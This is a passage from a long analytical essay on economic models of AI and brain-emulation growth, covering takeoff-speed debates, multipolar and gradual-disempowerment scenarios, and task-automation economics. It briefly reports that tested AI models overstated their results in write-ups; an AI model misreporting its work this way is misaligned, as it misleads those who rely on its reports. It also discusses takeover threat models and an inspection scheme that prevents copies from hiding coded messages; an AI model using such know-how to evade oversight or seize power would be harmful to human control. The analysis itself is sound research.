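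He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunters to city-states, nations and international alliances. But the trend has not been steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because empires broke up. The growth of alliances also doesn't show that the last few powers would merge, since each would have to give up its ability to resist the others.

### Copies that trust one another

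Uploads might make such a merger easier. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that the competitive economy Hanson described would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Much of superorganisms' advantage comes from being able to delete copies without objections. People work far better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save an upload at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times for jobs that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best, and delete the others.

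In the invented law trade, a copy costs $30,000 a year to run and earns the same. If the members of a superorganism produced 10% more, they could pay up to $33,000 a year for the same hardware. Their rivals could not match that price and would have to shut down. Subsistence wages, which Hanson attributes to competition among many families, would therefore help one family replace the others.

Shulman cited a 2009 survey of philosophers to show that some people might accept deletion. The philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone could believe that they survive in a copy and still refuse to die for a copy made last week. But selection among uploads needs only a few willing people at the start.

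His example of war challenges Hanson's view that uploads have no clear military implications. In the example, a surprise attack would completely destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, while for a superorganism the loss would be like its everyday deletions. If machine workers doubled every ten months, as in Hanson's growth model, the survivors could restore their numbers in under three years if enough factories were left. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter a superorganism much less than it would deter ordinary people.

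Rivals could also unite without fighting. Shulman imagined two states that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous technology. They set up joint inspection teams made of copies from both sides, running inside a program that everyone can examine. Each inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm. The teams may send only short, public messages, so that they cannot hide coded information in them, and the states regularly restore the teams to an earlier saved state so that they forget any secrets. With enough such teams, many states could become a singleton. Shulman thought this would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger that a power with bad values would rule permanently.

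### Hanson's answer to Shulman

Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain at large scale. Members of a team or a firm share more values than members of a nation, and he saw the same pattern in biology. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism that kept restarting from a single saved mind would therefore innovate less. Evolution has also made people good at loyal teamwork already, so pushing them further might make them somewhat less mentally agile.

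He thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. An upload could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Families of copies would already need property rights to protect themselves from other families, and they could apply the same rules among their own members with little extra effort. He concluded that uploads would, at most, form somewhat larger organisations than people do.

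This is a good answer for workplaces, where courts can enforce contracts, but it is less convincing for war and treaties, because no court has authority over the states involved. Shulman's proposal for inspectors also requires identical values only within a police force, not across a whole economy. One commenter on Hanson's post added that copies could disagree about nearly everything as long as each put the orders of the same hierarchy above its own life.

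### The multipolar case in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about a single machine that gains control of the world, but one chapter covers a *multipolar outcome*, in which many advanced agents compete and none controls the rest. Bostrom took much of that chapter from Hanson, including the ideas that wages would fall to subsistence level and that employers would start copies for short jobs and then delete them.

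Bostrom was more worried about this world than Hanson had been. Humans might live very well on their investments, but they could lose that wealth through fraud, theft or bad judgement, or divide it among too many descendants. He repeated his earlier warning that competition might eliminate consciousness, and compared the result to a Disneyland without children.

He also doubted that a multipolar world would last. Hanson's competitive economy could be only a stage on the way to a singleton. An upload economy might invent superintelligent AI, which would give somebody another chance at a decisive lead. Organisations staffed by loyal copies could grow larger than today's firms and governments, because they would lose less to idle or disloyal employees. States might also unite by treaty once they could verify each other's promises.

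### Harm without a villain

Later writers asked whether competition could be fatal even if nobody took control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted in March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", in which companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mainly with each other because they can negotiate faster. Soon they need nothing from anybody else.

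At first, people get abundant cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too much to shut it down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans die out.

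Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid losing business. The ending stays the same because the competitive pressure does. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. Fixing one company or one AI system would therefore not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

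The story doesn't fully explain why competition would end in disaster. A fully automated firm that obeyed its shareholders would be about as efficient as its rivals and would spend its profits on what the shareholders wanted, presumably including water and air. Critch gets his ending by supposing that the firms' real objectives are opaque results of their early training. In that case, the owners have already lost control of their companies, and competition explains why they took the risk better than it explains the final disaster. Pollution is an exception, because even obedient firms may damage resources that nobody owns.

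### Would law and trade keep the peace?

In 1994, Hanson considered what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized everything. He compared this to asking what would happen if our children refused to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security. He also wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because of friendship and partly because they know that blond people might be next and that nobody could say where the killing would end. He recommended integration and warned against banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic", and against treating them as property. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

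The comparison depends on short and tall people being about equally useful. If the tall disappeared, the short would lose doctors, customers and taxpayers. The short would also have no obvious place to stop, since everybody belongs to some minority. If humans no longer did useful work, uploads could take their property with little harm to the economy. They could also draw a clear line between workers and non-workers, although uploads who hoped to retire one day might hesitate to set the precedent.

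Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed this worry into a general argument that does not depend on a revolt. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Once machines do this work, governments and companies have less reason to look after people, even if every machine does exactly what its operator asks.

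The usual remedies might make matters worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Nor does wealth guarantee power. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong position at the start. (Many of the aristocrats stayed rich, so the example shows a loss of influence, not destitution.)

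*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names three oil-funded states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, as having little incentive to look after their people, and says most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. Their example suggests that people whose labour the state doesn't need may lose political rights well before they lose their income. The paper recommends taxing AI use soon, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens.

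Integration might even speed up the loss of control. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce as legal persons, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. If machine workers made up 1% of voters and doubled every ten months, they would outnumber human voters in about five and a half years. Hanson's equal institutions would then protect humans only if machine voters kept those institutions.

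*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a compromise in which AI agents operate through a special kind of company with a human owner. To the objection that this would hasten disempowerment, it replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that the owner has no reason to let the company's assets serve an AI's private goals. It relies on politics to protect against other kinds of disempowerment.

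### Would people notice in time?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit disappears when machines can do the work. But it doubts that handing over decisions must mean losing control. Human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that shared people's aims might serve them better. It also argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond with help from AI, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover might not.

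The first objection depends on whose aims the AI shares. Companies and governments will build and instruct most AI systems, and a system can fully carry out the aims of a ministry that neglects the public. Shareholders and voters with good AI advisers might restrain such organisations, but they would have to act while they still had the power to do so.

A slow change can also end abruptly. *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from November 2026, distinguishes two ways in which machines replace workers. Firms that mix people and machines may reduce their human share little by little. Where firms have already divided into human-only and machine-only, a small improvement in AI can put all the human-only firms out of business at once. If a machine-only office charges $101 for a contract and a human office charges $100, clients stay with the humans. If the machine-only office lowers its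 price to $99, they all have a reason to leave. Unemployment could rise gradually and then jump, so early experience might be a poor guide to how much time was left.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. He compares this resistance to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to displace them may likewise strike, form parties or demand bans long before it does, which could slow or reverse AI development or split it into different paths. He concludes that the largest disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

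Jedlička is right that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly runs in one direction. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect automated police and surveillance to make it less effective. Strikes and mutinies have force because employers need workers and governments need soldiers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when machines have replaced few people, but that is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

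## How did these models shape the argument over how fast AI would take off?

Strikes, treaties and new laws take time, so who ends up in control depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Hanson's 1990s models entered the argument over that speed mainly because he brought them in himself. On 20 June 2008 he published a blog post, *Outside View of the Singularity*, which reused the growth modes he had fitted ten years earlier. An outside view forecasts an event from the record of similar events, without a theory of its causes.

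Hanson made the same case at greater length that month in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum. Each past switch to a new growth mode had made the economy grow 60 to 250 times faster, and had taken much less time than the economy previously needed to double. The economy was doubling about every 15 years, so another such switch would make it double every three weeks to three months. He thought machines with human-level intelligence could cause this switch.

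### One project or a whole economy?

Five months later, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument they had begun on the Extropians list in 1998. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. A blog still used the word in September 2026 to introduce Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic.

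Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks an investor for money. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it soon dispersed.

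Hanson thought Engelbart had the key ideas, but that most tools also need thousands of small insights. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small team working alone can't get far ahead. He had said much the same about AI programming in 1998. He expected growth to speed up enormously, but across an economy whose firms buy from one another and copy one another's successes.

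Hanson then argued that one competitor could pull far ahead of the rest if quality depends on a few crucial choices, early wins help secure later ones, and rivals learn little about each other's work. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more widely. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily during those transitions.

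Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity and the advantage of early wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools may have made his team more productive, but they didn't improve the team's brains.

Yudkowsky objected to the growth modes mainly because they describe results and leave out causes. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he wrote that he would happily extrapolate Moore's law a few years ahead, because human engineers would still be doing the work. He expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced the engineers, but he declined to say by how much. He admitted that he had never thought of checking his theory against past growth curves until Hanson suggested it.

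Yudkowsky is right that a trend can break when its causes change. But a theory that predicts only a faster pace fits both a doubling and a thousandfold increase, and much of the dispute was about that difference. Hanson also didn't put great weight on the trend. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials broke off, Hanson put the chance of that at a quarter to a half. In a comment on Yudkowsky's later post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson protested that the projection had never been his whole case.

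The debate also returned to uploads. Hanson wrote a post called *Emulations Go Foom*, and Shulman, who published his paper on superorganisms two years later, wrote two on brain emulation.

### When does reinvested intelligence explode?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the disagreement into economic terms. He cited both of Hanson's 1998 papers, so their influence is direct. He accepted the model of machine workers as a formal account of an economic speed-up. But none of the machines in the model is smarter than a person, so it leaves out what would happen if smarter machines designed even smarter ones. Yudkowsky called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

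He borrowed a number from nuclear physics to explain it. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. For an AI, let k be the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible in the next round. The first unit then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Suppose the first round of improvement yields a gain of 1 unit, and each later round yields k times the gain of the round before. If k is below 1, the total gain never exceeds 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 units when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the total has no limit. When k is 1.1, the gain fifty rounds after the first is about 117 times as large.

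The length of a round matters as much as k. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Its output grew that slowly only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release late. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI could grow much faster by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, than if it had to wait for new chip factories.

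Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain takes exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3 (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting those 3 raises the gain only to 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and the economy speeds up gradually as AIs do more of the thinking. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short.

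Yudkowsky argued for the explosion partly from evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to invest the proceeds of farming or science in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. This evidence is suggestive, but evolution's difficulties may differ from an engineer's. Yudkowsky also had no measured value of k, and he presented measuring it as an open problem.

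He attributed the combustion view to Hanson and added in a footnote that Hanson had not confirmed it. The label fits what Hanson said about shared innovation but fits the growth modes badly, because an economy that goes from doubling every 15 years to doubling every few weeks is not changing gradually.

### Four years before one

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before they build the real thing. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, so growth should speed up visibly before the more capable AI arrives. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period, which takes growth of 19% a year, before it first doubles in one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year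 doubling.

Christiano thus sided with Hanson against the idea that a lone project would pull ahead of everyone else, and both measured change in doublings. These similarities don't establish that Hanson influenced Christiano. Christiano's argument about slightly worse machines doesn't depend on fitting growth modes.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the test to history, using estimates of world output that come mostly from Brad De Long, as Hanson's did. The industrial revolution passes the test, and the only failures come from the era of early farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and there was probably another failure between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

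Hanson's fitted curve for farming also fails, because when the first 1,400-year doubling begins, output is only about a fifth higher than it was 5,600 years earlier. His illustration of the next switch, to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, fails by much more, because the first one-year doubling would begin while the new mode was still too small to notice and the rest of the economy needed more than six years to double. A switch as smooth as the one to industry would also fail, but by less.

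Hanson, the best-known opponent of foom, had forecast a takeoff that counts as fast by Christiano's test. But the test measures only speed, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project or thousands of firms would cause the growth.

In Hanson's model of machine workers, output never doubles within one year, so only the two-year version of the test applies. The simplest form of the model fails that test because the economy goes straight from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. The form in which machines take over one job at a time should pass, because growth then speeds up gradually.

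World output may also be the wrong thing to measure, because regulation, slow construction and habit could hold it back while AI systems became powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone, in which case a test based on output would give no warning.

### Models of a software explosion

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His main variable was effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the second AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. If AI doubles the pace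 of progress halfway through, it takes three.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that early AIs speed up research a little and later ones do most of it, so the last part of takeoff goes fastest. If such AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 50% chance that it lasts less than three. He warned that these numbers were not robust. In his model, machines take over tasks step by step, as they take over jobs in Hanson's second model. But economists had built many task models in the meantime, so the similarity is weak evidence that Davidson's model descends from Hanson's.

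More recent models concentrate on software, because companies can improve it without waiting for factories. Suppose the number of computers stays fixed and AIs do all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software doubles the research effort. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

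times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 2, each takes 71% as long as the last, and a series that starts with six months would finish, on paper, in under two years. If r is one half, six months becomes twelve and then twenty-four. This restates Yudkowsky's question in quantities that one can try to measure. Hanson's bottlenecks come back as well, since researchers need computers for experiments, and more ideas may not help if nobody can test them.

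The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, *AI 2027*, in 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

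The group also forecasts when companies would rather lay off all their human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be 5 times as fast in eighteen months. Such a forecast depends heavily on how well programmers can judge their own speed.

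### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes two objections that apply to all these models. The first is about the burden of proof. Defenders of a singularity must argue that growth will keep accelerating until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims this unusual need correspondingly strong evidence rather than a few suggestive considerations.

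His second objection is that ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because semiconductor research expanded enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

The semiconductor figures can also support the case for acceleration. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over those years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. If better chips had supplied the extra researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the falling productivity. Drug research supports the opposite conclusion, because effort grew but results didn't. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but whether growth accelerates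 depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than ideas in AI research get harder to find.

The demand for strong evidence is harder to answer, at least for claims that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, but it applies less to smaller claims. Thorstad treats weaker economic versions of the hypothesis separately, as contentious but worth taking seriously, and Hanson's figure of 45% growth a year is one of these.

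### What AI now does for AI research

Until recently, nobody could quantify the feedback. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used an index of many benchmarks to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

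So far, the speed-up is evidence against a fizzle, and a gradual build-up is closer to what Christiano described than to a single breakthrough. An explosion still might not follow, because AI could double the pace of research once and then run into harder problems.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each step in the feedback from AI's abilities to research labour to AI progress. A moderate rise in abilities added much more research labour than he expected. That labour sped up progress even though the supply of computing power did not accelerate, which rules out the strictest views of computing as a bottleneck. A milder bottleneck could still appear later. He raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion only moderately and called one "far from inevitable". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

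Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In the 2008 dispute, Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close together. Anthropic evidently agrees that rivals could use what it knows, but if it keeps its secrets, one of Hanson's main reasons for expecting no single winner gets weaker.

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly than Davidson. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the probability of this was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually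 all tasks before 2028.

Their simpler extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of the methods start from the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If the true speed-up is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this is the top of the range one forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected for the year.

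Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, measured how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. That task length doubled about every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still improving exponentially now that METR has added much longer tasks. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

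Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. In these fields, a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. This uneven progress fits Hanson's model, in which machines take over one job at a time.

Epoch AI tested discovery more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human method, new to both models, in which an AI teaches itself from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their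 write-ups overstated the results.

This result favours Hanson and Thorstad over anyone who expects an AI to improve itself alone in the near future. However, it covers only one task. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, apparently because it remembered the human method, but it still didn't match the original.

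## What did later economists of AI growth keep, and what did they change?

If machines take over one job at a time, growth and wages depend on how much the remaining human jobs matter. Hanson gave one answer in 1998 with his second growth model. Most economists who have since worked on the question don't cite him, though they have often rebuilt parts of his reasoning.

Joseph Zeira published a similar model in the last 1998 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Hanson posted his own that autumn, too late for Zeira to have used it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a simple version of Zeira's model in which output is the product of many tasks:

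Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ.

The tasks' exponents add up to 1. People do each task until somebody automates it, and from then on one unit of capital does the work of one worker. If α is the combined exponent of the automated tasks, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. With technology improving by 1% a year, that is 1.5% when α is one-third, 3% when it is two-thirds and 10% when it is nine-tenths. An economy can build more machines out of its own output, so each improvement in technology adds more to growth when machines do more of the tasks.

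Hanson's job model multiplies jobs together in the same way. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and it implies that each task keeps a fixed share of total spending however cheap it becomes. It also implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but neither rose in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that this is because people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Trammell and Korinek accept that new tasks have partly offset automation, but point out that this can't continue once machines match every ability people use at work, because the machines could then do the new tasks too.

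### When the last human tasks set the limit

Aghion and colleagues explained the historical record differently. They treated tasks as links in a chain, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If machines do a fraction b of the tasks, output is

Y = A × [b × (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is capital, L is labour and ρ is negative. The closer ρ is to zero, the closer this comes to the Cobb-Douglas form.

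An example is an office with one lawyer, who could finish one contract a day without machines. Machines do the searching and drafting, and she does the negotiating. The table shows the office's contracts per day when ρ is −1.

| Machines | Half automated, Cobb-Douglas | Half automated, weak link | 90% automated, Cobb-Douglas | 90% automated, weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
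| 100 | 20 | 4.0 | 87 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 4.0 | 694 | 93 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4 | no limit | 100 |

With half the work automated, the weak-link office gains almost nothing by going from 100 machines to 1,000. As machines become plentiful, the pay for machine work falls towards zero and the lawyer's pay approaches the value of the office's whole output. In Hanson's example where humans keep a .05 share of output, growth still reaches 31% a year because that share does not rise. With weak links, the share going to human work rises until growth from adding machines stops.

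Growth then continues only if automation does. With ρ at −1, halving the human tasks quadruples the ceiling, so automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year raises the ceiling by 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues simulated such an economy. Growth settled at about 2% and labour kept around two-thirds of income, even as the share of tasks done by people fell toward zero. This is a strong alternative to Hanson's account, because near-complete automation produces ordinary growth. The result requires that some tasks always remain for people, and that people build machines fast enough to do the others.

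The chapter distinguishes two kinds of explosion that can occur if no human tasks remain. When machines make all goods, the growth rate rises forever but is finite at every date. When they also do all research, output can become infinite at a finite date. Under Cobb-Douglas, partially automating both goods production and research may be enough to make output infinite at a finite date. The published proof of this claim contained a mistake, which Trammell found and repaired. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

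Superintelligence would not necessarily remove the bottleneck. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. Hanson made a similar argument in June 1998, when he doubted that any single technology could start explosive growth.

Aghion and colleagues raise an objection that Hanson didn't. An inventor earns profits until somebody invents something better. Suppose machines find new basic technologies instantly, but people still have to turn them into products. Each product would be obsolete as soon as it appeared, so nobody would pay for the human stage, and growth would stop. If machines did that stage too, growth could explode again. Their chapter cites Vinge's 1993 essay and Yudkowsky's paper on the intelligence explosion, but nothing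 by Hanson.

### Growth without cheaper computers

The February 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey cites Hanson, rebuilds his model with land as a fixed input, and reports his jump in annual growth from 4.3% to 45%. Wages fall towards zero in the rebuilt model, as they do in his.

The September 2025 revision takes two ideas from Hanson. One is that rising wages will eventually make machine workers profitable even if the machines never get cheaper. Suppose a machine lawyer must earn $800,000 a year to be worth building, while a human lawyer's pay starts at $100,000 and grows by 2% a year. Firms would start buying the machines after about 105 years. By this argument, full automation will eventually happen as long as such machines are possible at some price and wages keep rising.

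The other idea is to include land, or natural resources in general, as an input in fixed supply that other inputs can partly replace. With a constant population, the growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of output that goes to inputs that can't be increased. Before full automation, those inputs are labour and land, which together receive about two-thirds of output. Afterwards, only land is left, and Trammell and Korinek put its share below 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year, a fall in the share from two-thirds to 5% raises growth from 1.5% to 20% a year.

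This makes the forecast of fast growth depend less on falling computer prices. Hanson's exponents add up to .77, which limits growth as much as a fixed input with a 23% share would. If computer prices stopped falling, the economy in his model would grow by only 4.3% a year after full automation. The later calculation gets to 20% without any special fall in computer prices, because it assumes that a much smaller share of the economy cannot expand. Doubting that Moore's law will continue is therefore a good reason to reject Hanson's 45%, but a much weaker reason to reject the 20%.

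The usual objection to growth this fast is that natural resources will limit it. Trammell and Korinek answer that resources' share of output is not noticeably rising, and that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. They accept that resources may eventually hold growth back.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review helped make explosive growth, often defined as 30% a year or more, a research question. Erdil and Besiroglu considered regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

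### Automating production or research

Hanson's main model automates the production of goods and lets technology improve at a fixed rate. Trammell and Korinek treat research separately, using a standard equation:

growth of technology ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ.

R is the number of researchers, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With human researchers, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the population growth rate. If machines do the research and people still make the goods, the multiple becomes λ/(β − λ).

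One well-known estimate puts λ/β at about a third. With population growing by 1% a year, automating research would then raise technological progress from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, too small a rise to call an explosion. Another estimate, which allows for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession has expanded, puts λ/β at three-fifths. Copying the best researcher, as Hanson's uploads would allow, avoids this fall in ability. With the higher estimate, automating research would raise progress from 0.6% to 1.5% a year.

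These are long-run rates, and growth could be much faster in the years just after automation. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain performing 10^15 computations per second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, which happens to match the growth rate of machine workers in Hanson's model.

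Research and production also reinforce each other. Under Cobb-Douglas and the lower estimate of λ/β, fully automated research starts a growth explosion once machines also do more than two-thirds of production. If research can't be divided among many minds, or if slow experiments limit its speed, there may be no explosion. Trammell and Korinek therefore regard automating production as the surer way to much faster growth, and automating research as a way to reach it sooner.

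Their conclusions on wages are less definite. When land is fixed and technology improves only capital, wages still rise if machines are an imperfect enough substitute for people. How imperfect they must be depends on reproducible inputs' share of output. At a 95% share, wages rise unless a 1% fall in the price of capital relative to labour makes firms use at least 20% more capital per worker, which would make people and machines very nearly interchangeable. At Hanson's 77%, the threshold is a little over 4%, so wages fall much more easily.

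Hanson used horses as an example of workers that machines first complemented and then replaced. The example is a somewhat weaker warning than it seems, because people still spend a good deal on horses, although this spending did not help most working horses of the 1920s. Korinek has suggested that people may likewise keep paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services, and for human oversight of AI.

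### Wages can collapse early

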